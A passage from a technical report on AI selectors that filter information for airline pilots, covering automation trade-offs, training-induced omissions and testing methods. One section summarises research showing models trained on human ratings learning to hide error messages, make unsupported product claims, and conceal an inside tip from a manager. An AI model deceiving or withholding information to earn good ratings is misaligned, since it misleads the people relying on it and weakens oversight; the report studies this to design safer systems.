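Suppose performance is best with medium automation and worst with high automation. Of the three pairs of automation levels, performance rises with automation in one and falls in two, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A value of +1 or −1 means that performance changes in the same direction in every pair, however small the differences are.

| What rises or falls with more automation | Experiments | Average τ |
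|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the clearest result. The evidence for a loss of awareness is less consistent. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts.

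The meta-analysis also found a sharper trade-off when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of that boundary, the average τ rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation and can take over more easily.

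Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group, so the second figure, −0.90, is not a reliable estimate of how much worse pilots would perform. The boundary is still plausible, and it agrees with the extra harm from wrong commands in the icing experiment.

### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computerised help. Their measured situational awareness rose with more automation, and none of the predicted effects on workload or on performance when something failed appeared. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results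 from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the computerised system that helped the crews continued to work. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when the aid itself fails.
- The awareness test asked which plant measurements were important, but not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
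- The operators' own ratings indicated that they felt less involved in the process with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- With eight crews in each order of conditions, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect on performance.
- It included no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory, so they saw no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative. In an earlier paper, *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, they had argued that designers should not rely on a model whose predictions have weak support in complex work.

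The objections that matter most for filtering concern what failed and how the crews' awareness was measured. A crew that handles a broken valve well because the aid displays the right information might not do so if the aid omitted the valve. A pilot may also know that traffic matters without knowing that an aircraft is missing from the display. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that automation always reduces experts' awareness. The evidence from both sides leaves the size of the trade-off among airline pilots uncertain.

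A failed aid can be hard to distinguish from a failure in the system it monitors. On Air France 447, the speed probes failed first. The rule that later silenced the stall warning worked as designed, but the crew lost a correct warning.

### Evidence about filtering and evidence about advice

Filtering belongs to the first stage of automation, before the boundary where the meta-analysis found the sharpest losses. This is limited evidence that filtering is safer than recommending an action, because the meta-analysis measured what happened after a complete breakdown, when participants had to take over the task by hand. A filter usually fails less obviously, by leaving out one item while the rest of the display looks normal.

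Skitka's unannounced events are closer to this situation. The students missed 41% of these events with the gauges in view. They would probably have missed more if a selector had hidden the relevant gauge, because they would also have needed to suspect a problem and know where to look. The result therefore applies more directly to a display that dims items than to one that removes them.

The false fire message and the icing commands mainly show what can happen when automation gives wrong advice, whereas a filter can mislead a crew with information that is correct but incomplete. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) similarly distinguish missing advice from incorrect advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, and examine each at the first failure after a long run of correct performance. First failures matter especially for airline crews, who may go years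 without noticing an automation failure. Many experiments present several failures in a session, and people usually detect later failures better than the first.

Filtering and advice become hard to separate when a system ranks options. Mosier and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Dorneich and colleagues in which airline pilots under high workload tended to choose the system's top plan even though a better one was available. The pilots did not notice that the automation had left out critical information. Explaining the recommendation did not improve their decisions, and it increased their trust when the information was poor. An explanation based only on the data the system used can make an incomplete answer more convincing without revealing what is missing.

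The experiments with newer AI aids do not show whether pilots check for omitted information. Neither the test of guidance based on brain signals nor the comparison of LISA with a language model deliberately removed an item to see whether pilots would notice. The diversion study did test missing traffic data, but its aid used a fixed formula.

*GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates all four stages at once, while the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from trained operators with clearly limited tasks. It is not yet known whether the effect is stronger, weaker or different with generative AI. Pilots have more training than most users of these systems, so the earlier findings probably apply better to them than to the general public. But an assistant that finds information, interprets it and recommends an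 action in a single answer gives the pilot no separate list of what it considered, so the pilot would have to repeat at least part of the search to discover an omission.

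## How a learned selector comes to withhold needed information

If pilots rarely discover omissions, it matters a great deal how often the selector makes them. A learned selector can hide a needed item even though no one decided that it should. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it does well on some measure, such as agreement with past examples or ratings from pilots. This can lead to omissions in four ways. Critical items may be too rare to affect the measure, past records may cover only what an earlier system displayed, the measure may improve when the display shows less, or conditions may change after training.

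### Rare items and the average loss

Many models learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far their predictions are from the right answers. With the common logarithmic loss, a model's loss on an item is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. Training usually minimises the average loss over all items, and this average can be low even when the model makes large errors on a few of them.

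Suppose that 10 of 100,000 training notices are critical, and a developer has to choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the 99,990 ordinary notices | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Probability the model gives that a critical notice is needed | 90% | 1% |
| Loss on each critical notice | 0.105 | 4.605 |
| Average loss on all notices | 0.1000 | 0.0995 |

Model B has the lower average loss because its tiny advantage on ordinary notices outweighs its serious errors on the ten critical ones. With a cut-off of 10%, however, it would hide every critical notice. Training can favour common items in the same way whenever improving on them competes with improving on rare ones. A larger model may improve on both, but with only ten critical examples it can also memorise them without learning what makes a notice critical.

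### Logs of what pilots opened

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may instead use records of which notices pilots opened on past flights. These logs contain no evidence about notices the old system did not display, a problem that *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls exposure bias. Items near the top of a list also attract more attention, whether or not they are relevant. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), on unused ebooks in academic libraries, warns that people who seem uninterested in an item have often not been exposed to it.

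Suppose crews need taxiway notices and crane notices equally often, on 10% of flights each, and open them whenever they need them and can see them. Over 1,000 flights, the old system displays the taxiway notices every time but the crane notices only 20 times. The log will contain about 100 openings of taxiway notices and two of crane notices. A model that counts every unopened notice as unneeded, even if it was never displayed, will estimate that crews need crane notices on 0.2% of flights. It will rank them low, and the next log will contain even fewer openings of them. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes this feedback loop in online recommendations.

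The usual correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each opening by the probability that the system displayed the item. For the crane notices, 2 / 0.02 = 100, which is the right answer. But each opening now counts as 50, so a single chance opening changes the estimate by half. There is also a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 displays produce no openings. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes this instability when the chance of display is small. The correction cannot work for items the old system never displayed, which include every new type of notice when it is introduced.

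Even a perfect correction would recover only what pilots would have opened, which may not be what they needed. A hurried crew can skip an important notice, and the Air Canada pilots at San Francisco read the message about the closed runway but did not remember the closure.

### Ratings from people who cannot see what is missing

Developers can train the selector without logs by rewarding it for low workload or good pilot ratings. Showing less information often improves both, because a pilot rating a display can see clutter but not what has been left out.

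Suppose that showing a group of notices does 3 units of harm per flight by cluttering the display. Hiding them avoids this, but on 5% of flights the crew needs one of them, and its absence does 100 units of harm. Hiding the notices therefore does 5 units of harm on average, so showing them is better. But a pilot looking at the tidy display may think there is only a 1% chance that it lacks something important, and so estimate the harm of hiding at 1 unit. Training on that pilot's ratings will favour hiding the notices. The ratings would favour showing them only if pilots put that chance above 3%.

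Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result about this problem. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training steers the system towards what they prefer. In their model, the system sees the whole situation but the person sees only part of it. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and O(s) what the person observes of it. The person gives probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each sequence s′ that might explain the observation. Standard training then maximises the average of

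G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

when it should maximise the average of G(s). In other words, it rewards events that look good to the person.

The theorem applies when the behaviour that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the one that training favours must then have at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the person overestimates the results by more, on average, and the behaviour looks better to them. Hiding the notices in the example above has this fault. The definition depends on the person's error and does not require the system to intend anything.
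- *Overjustification* means that the person underestimates the results by less, but the true results are worse. A selector would have this fault if it filled the screen with confirmations that all was well because raters distrusted an empty one.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that people choose the better-looking example more reliably as the difference in expected value grows. Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small software-installation tasks and a simulated rater. In one task, the system learns to hide error messages if the rater is not suspicious enough. None of these results come from cockpits. The theorem describes what training favours in the limit, and does not predict how often a real selector would omit something.

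Knowing what the rater believes can help. When Lang and colleagues built the simulated rater's beliefs into training, the system found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, one of them by luck, while standard training found it in none. In the remaining case, several sets of values would have produced identical feedback, so more comparisons could not have revealed the right one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs more simply, as judgments about features such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. It identifies when the ambiguity disappears, but it is also theoretical. A developer would still have to find out what pilots assume about a display that shows them nothing unusual.

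### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Later experiments with shopping assistants support the concern about ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a language model on ratings of its advice and another on ratings that took account of a simulated outcome of the purchase. A larger language model supplied the training ratings. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other without seeing the products' features themselves.

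| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's ratings barely distinguished the two versions before they learned whether the product met their needs. A pilot who rates a briefing before the flight likewise doesn't yet know whether it will meet their needs.

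*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, measured how training for user satisfaction changed a shopping assistant's claims. When the assistant had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had it 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. These figures count unsupported or false claims rather than omissions, but true but misleading statements also became more common and more harmful. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to a modern cockpit assistant.

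*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether concealment depends on what the recipient already knows. In a stock-trading scenario, two language models preferred to conceal an inside tip 33 and 13 percentage points more often when their manager did not know about it. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers framed the scenario, and a follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

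### When hiding information serves the user

Better ratings would not remove every reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user. Each sees only part of the situation, and only the user knows the user's preferences. An action interferes with observation if another available action would give the user more information and is otherwise equivalent. Even the best possible assistant sometimes takes such an action, for one of three reasons.

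A learned selector may have information that it cannot convey to the user directly. In one example, a user asks for a list of software versions, and the assistant removes those that are incompatible with the rest of the computer, which leads the user to a version that works. A diversion display that leaves out airports whose runways are too short would help a pilot in the same way.

The assistant may also need to learn what the user prefers. In another example, it makes two similar computers look like different kinds, so that the user's choice reveals a preference it can use later. This is good for the user in the model, but a cockpit display that misrepresented an option in order to learn about the pilot would be very hard to defend.

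The remaining reason is that people make mistakes, and less information can make a decision easier. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user chooses correctly with probability

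1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference in expected value. With the summary, d is 4, the user is right 98.2% of the time, and the average result is 3.93. With the manual, the user is right 73.1% of the time when d is 1 and 99.9% when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The summary is slightly better, but only because the formula makes people err more when the options are close. The researchers did not test this on people.

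The first two reasons would not apply if the user and the assistant could tell each other everything without time or effort. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real communication takes both. In a cockpit, that is why information is filtered at all. Users who know how the assistant selects can also learn from what it omits. For example, someone who knows that a list omits only incompatible versions learns more from it than from the full list. Pilots can learn the conditions of a fixed inhibit, although most of the PSA pilots interviewed did not know the height limit on resolution advisories, but a learned ranker may have no rule short enough to teach them.

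Hiding items can also do harm even when the assistant is designed to share the user's goals, because it can remove information that only the user could have interpreted. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant with no private information did worse the more it hid. The more private information the assistant had, the more it could usefully hide, up to a point. On Qantas Flight 32, the second officer had seen fuel leaking from the wing, and a selector without that observation could have misjudged which fuel data the crew needed. The simulation results concern ideal assistants in simple games, not cockpits, but they show that aligning a selector's goals with the crew's would not by itself stop it from withholding information. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing systems that disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

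### Conditions that change after training

A selector that was accurate in training can also omit needed items later because conditions have changed. Suppose it hides any notice with less than a 2% chance of being needed. In its training data, crews needed only 5 of 1,000 notices about satellite-navigation interference, so it estimates a 0.5% chance that such a notice is needed and hides it. If it shows all 995 other notices that crews needed, its recall on the training data is still 99.5%.

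The airline then opens routes through a region with frequent interference, where crews need 100 of every 1,000 such notices. The selector's software is unchanged, so it still hides them all. If nothing else changes, its recall falls to 995/1,095, or about 91%. New sensors, revised procedures or a different notice format could have similar effects. The selector itself could also have this effect if crews stop opening items they once checked and the developer trains the next version on their new habits.

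### Weighting omissions by their cost

The most direct way to correct for the rarity of critical items is to multiply the loss on each one by a weight that reflects the harm of omitting it. In the example with 100,000 notices, any weight above about 2.2 makes Model A the better choice.

Large weights create other problems. If missing a needed item counts 1,000 times as much as showing an unneeded one, the ratio used earlier for collision alerts, the selector would show anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being needed, which could bring back much of the clutter. The ten critical notices would also carry about 9% of the total weight in training, so one wrong label among them could noticeably distort the model. Weighting also cannot help if the training data has no examples of a critical item, or if the log wrongly marks the item as unneeded.

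### Random display in simulation

Developers can fill gaps in the logs by displaying some low-ranked items at random and recording whether pilots use them. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains the benefit using headline tests from the website Upworthy. The site assigned headlines to readers at random and kept the article and image fixed, so differences in clicks reflected the wording alone. In ordinary recommendation logs, clicks reflect both an item's appeal and how often and where the system displayed it.

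If a simulator displayed the crane notices at random on half of 1,000 flights, crews would open about 50 of them, and each would count as 2 openings instead of 50. Simulation avoids distracting crews or hiding notices from them on real flights. But the scenarios have to include situations in which a notice matters, such as a crane near the approach path, so designers still need to foresee the danger or draw on past incidents.

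Instructors could also use the simulator to get better ratings, by showing the crew after a session what the selector hid and how the flight turned out before asking for a rating. The shopping experiment took a similar approach, but a simulated outcome reveals only the kinds of harm that the simulator represents.

### A fixed rule layer around the model

The strongest protection against a known danger is a fixed list of items that always reach the crew, however the model ranks them. For a briefing tool, the list might include every runway closure at the departure, destination and alternate airports during the planned hours, with a margin for delays. The model would rank only the remaining notices. Such a list would have shown the Air Canada crew the closure of runway 28L, even though they were due to land on 28R.

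The layer has to work on the original data and display the original wording, because any learned stage before it could have dropped the item or its details. Training cannot weaken these rules, and an engineer can test each one separately.

Its benefit depends on which items it covers. Let f be the share of needed items that the list covers, and r the model's recall on the rest. If the rules always work, overall recall is

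f + (1 − f) × r

If the list covers 80% of needed items and the model finds 95% of the others, recall is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 99%. But engineers tend to list familiar dangers, so the model has to find the unusual ones, for which it has the fewest examples. If it finds only 60% of those, overall recall is 92%.

The layer cannot pass an item that nobody thought to list, and it handles items poorly when their importance depends on a combination of circumstances. Two minor notices, one about failed approach lights and one about a crane, might matter only together and only in fog. Engineers could write a rule for that case, but not for every combination. The layer also fails if the data never arrive, if a notice uses wording the rule does not cover, or if the rule is wrong for the situation, like the one that silenced the stall warning on Air France 447.

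Adding more mandatory items to the list eventually defeats its purpose. After an incident, adding an item is easier to justify than removing one, much as fear of liability has filled briefing packages with notices. If a screen has room for 10 notices and the rules pass 15, the notices still have to be ranked, and a runway closure in 14th place may be as easy to miss as one on page 8.

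## Testing the selector without pilots

A fixed list of mandatory items protects crews only from dangers that engineers have foreseen. To find out what else the selector hides that crews should see, engineers can run it on thousands of test cases before any pilot uses it. Each case needs a list of the items the crew should see, so that testers can compare it with the display and identify omissions.

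### Building the list of needed items

Analysts can start with a task analysis, in which they divide a flight into tasks, such as briefing an approach, and record the information each task requires. The engineers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate used this method. It covers routine work well but can miss information that matters only when something goes wrong.

Hazard analysis starts from the harm. One method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), suits omissions because it does not assume that anything has broken. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. Thomas (2020) describes the steps in *STPA Introduction*. Analysts define the losses and hazards, then model who or what controls each part of the system. They then identify unsafe control actions, followed by the scenarios that could lead to them.

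An action can be unsafe in several ways, and one of them is that the system does not provide it. If analysts treat "show this notice" as an action, they can apply the same categories to a selector. For the closure of runway 28L at San Francisco, the result might look like this:

| How the output can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The crew expects two lit runways and lines up with a taxiway |
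| Provided when it does harm | An expired closure pushes a current one off the first page |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The notice appears after the crew has briefed the approach |
| Stopped too soon | The notice disappears when the crew is assigned 28R |

Analysts can do this while the selector is still easy to change, or after it has entered service. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting early for AI systems because it reduces the need for later repairs.

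The list is the weak point of every test that uses it, because the test can't penalise a selector for hiding a needed item that analysts left out. An analyst who assumed that a crew landing on 28R needs only notices about 28R would have counted the omission of the 28L closure as a success. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, criticises older methods such as fault trees for overlooking flawed requirements. Analysts can use STPA to look for such flaws, but they still have to imagine the scenario.

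Suppose the list covers 90% of the items crews need, and the selector shows 99.9% of those but only half of the rest. Its recall measured against the list is 99.9%, but its true recall is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 95%. More test cases built from the same list would not reveal the difference.

Two teams can estimate how many kinds of item they have missed by making separate lists and comparing them. If one team lists 50 kinds, the other lists 40, and 36 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 36, or about 56. Together they have found 54, so about two are probably missing. But teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes this estimate too low.

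### Planted items and paired cases

Once engineers have a list, they can insert a critical item among routine ones and check whether the selector shows it. For example, they might take a real briefing package with no closures at the destination and add a closure notice. They then know the selector should show that notice, without asking an expert to label the whole package.

Engineers need to test the notice in several wordings, at different positions in the package and in different phases of flight. One version might state that the runway is closed, while another implies it through technical jargon, as Liu and colleagues found in real notices. With 20 wordings, five positions and four phases, one closure produces 400 test cases. Engineers should report results separately for each wording, position and phase, because a selector that fails on only one wording would still score 95% overall.

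The planted notices must also resemble real ones. If one engineer writes them all, the selector may detect them by that person's writing style, so a separate team should prepare them and not show them to the developers.

Paired cases test whether the selector responds to the fact that makes an item relevant. For example, if a runway closes from 23:00 to 08:00, engineers run the same package twice, changing only the arrival time from 02:00 to 18:00.

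| Arrival at 02:00 | Arrival at 18:00 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Hidden | The selector takes account of the hours |
| Shown | Shown | It may show every closure, which is safe but adds clutter |
| Hidden | Hidden | It may ignore the hours or give closures too low a score |
| Hidden | Shown | It may have misread the hours |

A test that used only planted items could not distinguish the first two rows. Times near the limit need different treatment. Air Canada 759 was due to land three minutes after a runway closure began, so a selector should also show such a notice for flights due shortly before the closure. Engineers can reverse the method by changing something irrelevant, such as the flight number, and checking that the selection stays the same.

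### Sensor faults and recorded flights

Selectors for alerts and traffic also need tests with bad data. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) lists causes that engineers can turn into test faults, including missing or delayed feedback, inaccurate measurements and wrong external information. Engineers might freeze a reading, shift it by a fixed amount, delay it or remove it.

Testers should introduce the fault at the sensor so that the test includes all its consequences. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS did not do this, so it left out the other alerts that pilots would face. Tests should also combine conditions. A test that combined a deep stall with a measured speed below 60 knots would have revealed that the A330's stall warning could stop during a stall.

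Engineers can test the selector on recorded flights instead of invented scenarios. They feed it the recorded data and compare its choices with the information the crew turned out to need. Accidents provide difficult cases with detailed investigations, while ordinary flights show how much clutter the selector would produce. Developers must keep the test accidents out of the training data, or the selector may do well on them only because it was trained on them.

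The flight in a replay also does not change with the new display. If the selector shows a warning that the original crew never received, the recorded aircraft still follows its original path. Engineers can confirm that the warning would have appeared, but they need a simulation to estimate what would have happened next.

### Simulated encounters and the search for failures

Collision-avoidance engineers run such simulations on a very large scale. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results comparing TCAS with a prototype of ACAS Xa in several sets of simulated encounters. It uses the same definition of a near midair collision as the Washington simulations.

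| Encounters in the set | Near midair collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | With ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The improvement ranges from 17% to 54% depending on the encounters, so even a test of 75 million cases measures safety only for the mix of situations engineers included. The rates are useful for comparing the two systems, but they don't explain the remaining failures.

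Adaptive stress testing looks for those failures directly. In an ordinary simulation, a random number generator determines how each pilot turns, climbs or descends. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses the generator's starting numbers, called seeds, and learns which choices bring the aircraft closer together. The algorithm works without information about the inner workings of ACAS X, so Lee and colleagues could test ACAS X as a sealed program supplied by the FAA.

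The search tries to maximise a total reward:

reward = sum of log p over all steps + R, if there is a near midair collision

reward = sum of log p over all steps − d, if there is none

Here p is the likelihood of each simulated step, R is a bonus for finding a failure, and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The penalty d guides the search towards closer encounters. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so a plausible sequence of events scores higher than an improbable one.

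Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near midair collisions in 18. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first command, so obeying it brought them closer together. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were told to fly the same vertical rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

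The algorithm searched for failures in encounters that were already risky, so these percentages are not failure rates in service. Given the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near midair collisions, and a tester who relied on it could have concluded that there were none to find.

The researchers also ran both collision-avoidance systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found failures unique to ACAS X in 10 of them and failures unique to TCAS in 22. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A similar comparison of two selectors could identify information that pilots need and the old selector displayed, but the new one hides.

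To adapt the method to a briefing tool, engineers would define a failure as hiding an item on the needed list and let the search vary the wording, delays and order of notices. The simulator would still limit what the search could find. Lee and colleagues, for example, assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist.

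### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers run n independent cases and find no omissions. If the true omission rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. The table also lists the labelling time, assuming an expert needs five minutes per case to decide what the selector should show.

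| Omission rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 250 million hours |

A small team can test the cases required for the first row. The second row needs planted items or simulations that supply the answers automatically. For a rate of one in a billion, the order of magnitude that aviation authorities use for catastrophic failures, computers could process the three billion cases required, but nobody has that many independent, realistic cases with known answers. Assurance at that level has to come partly from the design, for example a rule simple enough to check completely.

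A single omission in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the omission rate to about 4.7/3,000, or 1 in 630. Engineers can correct the fault, but they then need new cases for the next test because they have fitted the selector to the old ones.

Variants of the same notice also count for less than separate notices. If each notice appears in m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

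n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 300 notices are each tested in 10 versions, and results for versions of the same notice have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as about 545 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Planting needed items in test cases measures how often the selector omits them, without waiting for flights that need them. If a notice matters on one flight in 1,000, and the selector omits it in at most one in 1,000 such cases, the selector will omit the notice when it matters on at most one flight in a million. This estimate needs reliable records of how often the notice matters, and planted cases that resemble those flights.

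### A bound on missed items

Testers can also use labelled cases to choose the selector's cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that limits the expected share of needed items a model misses and works with any scoring model.

Let λ be a setting that makes the selector show more as it rises, and let R(λ) be the average share of needed notices missed in n labelled briefings. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

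(n × R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable average loss, and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1, the loss when the selector misses everything. Adding B allows for the selector missing everything in the next briefing. With 999 briefings and a limit of 1%, the missed shares may add up to no more than 9, because (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%.

The formula also sets a minimum number of briefings. Even with no misses, 1/(n + 1) must not exceed α, which requires at least 99 briefings for a limit of 1% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, the method uses the most cautious setting, which for a briefing tool means showing everything.

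In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 labelled photographs to limit the share of missed objects to 10%. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.96%. The method worked as predicted, but a 10% miss rate is far too high for critical notices.

The guarantee covers an average over all future briefings, so a selector could meet a 1% limit while missing every notice of a rare kind. Developers can set a separate limit for each kind and use the most cautious of the resulting settings, but they then need enough examples of each kind.

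The guarantee also requires the next briefing to come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. In the earlier example of satellite-navigation interference, the selector missed 0.5% of needed notices on the old routes and about 9% on the new ones. It could have met a 1% limit before the change, and developers could not have learned from the formula that it exceeded the limit afterwards. Developers can reweight the old briefings if they know how the mix of flights has changed, but reweighting cannot make up for a kind of notice that never appeared in them.

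The method also requires that showing more notices never increases the share missed. A ranked list meets this condition, but a language model that writes a summary of fixed length may drop a needed notice when it receives more notices to summarise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still work approximately in such cases, with an error that grows in proportion to √(log m / n) for m candidate settings and n briefings. With 100 settings and 10,000 briefings, that term is about 0.02 before any constant factor, so the error could be twice as large as a 1% limit on the share missed.

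A strict limit on misses usually adds clutter, though training the model better can reduce the clutter. In a test on tumour images, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports 23–42% fewer false positives when the limit was built into training than when it was applied afterwards.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification covers every input in a specified range, including ones no tester would think to try. The best-known aviation example concerns ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. ACAS Xu advises turns using a table of penalties that takes up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

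Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network contains 300 units that compute max(0, x), so each unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. For any fixed combination of units passing numbers on, the whole network can be treated as a set of linear equations. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If it rules out every violation, it has proved the property.

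| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead | The network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | It advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | It never advises a strong turn | No answer before the time limit |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | It advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violation found |

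The result in the first row rules out an omission in which the network would advise "clear of conflict" when the pilot needed a command. This result holds only for the ranges of distance, angle and speed that the researchers specified. The violation in the last row confirmed a mismatch between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

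The property being checked can be wrong. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated another property, but later judged the behaviour acceptable. Verification therefore depends on the analysts' list as much as testing does.

Some of the original proofs took days, but the tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and finding violations in 47.

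The competition also included an image network with 138 million parameters. The best tool solved all 18 cases for this network, but these concerned small changes to particular images. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, remain harder to verify. The two in the competition had only two or three layers, because the competing team that proposed them had simplified them to make verification easier.

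The closest case to a briefing tool was a pair of small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each. A separate language model converted each sentence and its paraphrases into numerical points, and verification tools checked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the region around those points. The best tools found a wrong answer in 662 of 1,080 regions and proved that the classifiers were correct throughout the other 418. Some of the wrong answers may occur at points that match no real sentence, but the classifiers clearly lacked a general guarantee against rewording. The proofs also did not cover the language model that produced the points.

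Eight of the 13 verification tools, including the overall winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check. For now, engineers could realistically verify a small ranker that works on fields such as runway status and arrival time, but not a large language model that reads the notices.

### A test plan for a NOTAM selector

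Suppose an airline has a selector that hides 32 of the 40 notices in an average briefing. Fixed rules let through the five kinds of notice that report the most serious dangers, such as closures at the destination, and a small neural network ranks the rest.

Two teams of pilots and dispatchers build separate lists of needed notices using task analysis and STPA. The airline merges the lists into 30 kinds of notice, keeping any kind that only one team named. For realistic wording, it can use *Knots*, which has 12,347 notices from 194 flight information regions, the blocks of airspace used to organise air traffic services. It still needs its own complete briefing packages, because a notice's relevance depends on the flight.

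Experts then label 1,999 packages, and the developers use them to set the ranker's cut-off for an average miss rate of 1%. To meet that target, the shares missed in each package may add up to no more than 19 across all 1,999 packages. After that, the developers freeze the selector, and a separate team tests it on new packages.

| Test | Cases | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Planted notices of the five most dangerous kinds | 3,000 different packages per kind | No omissions |
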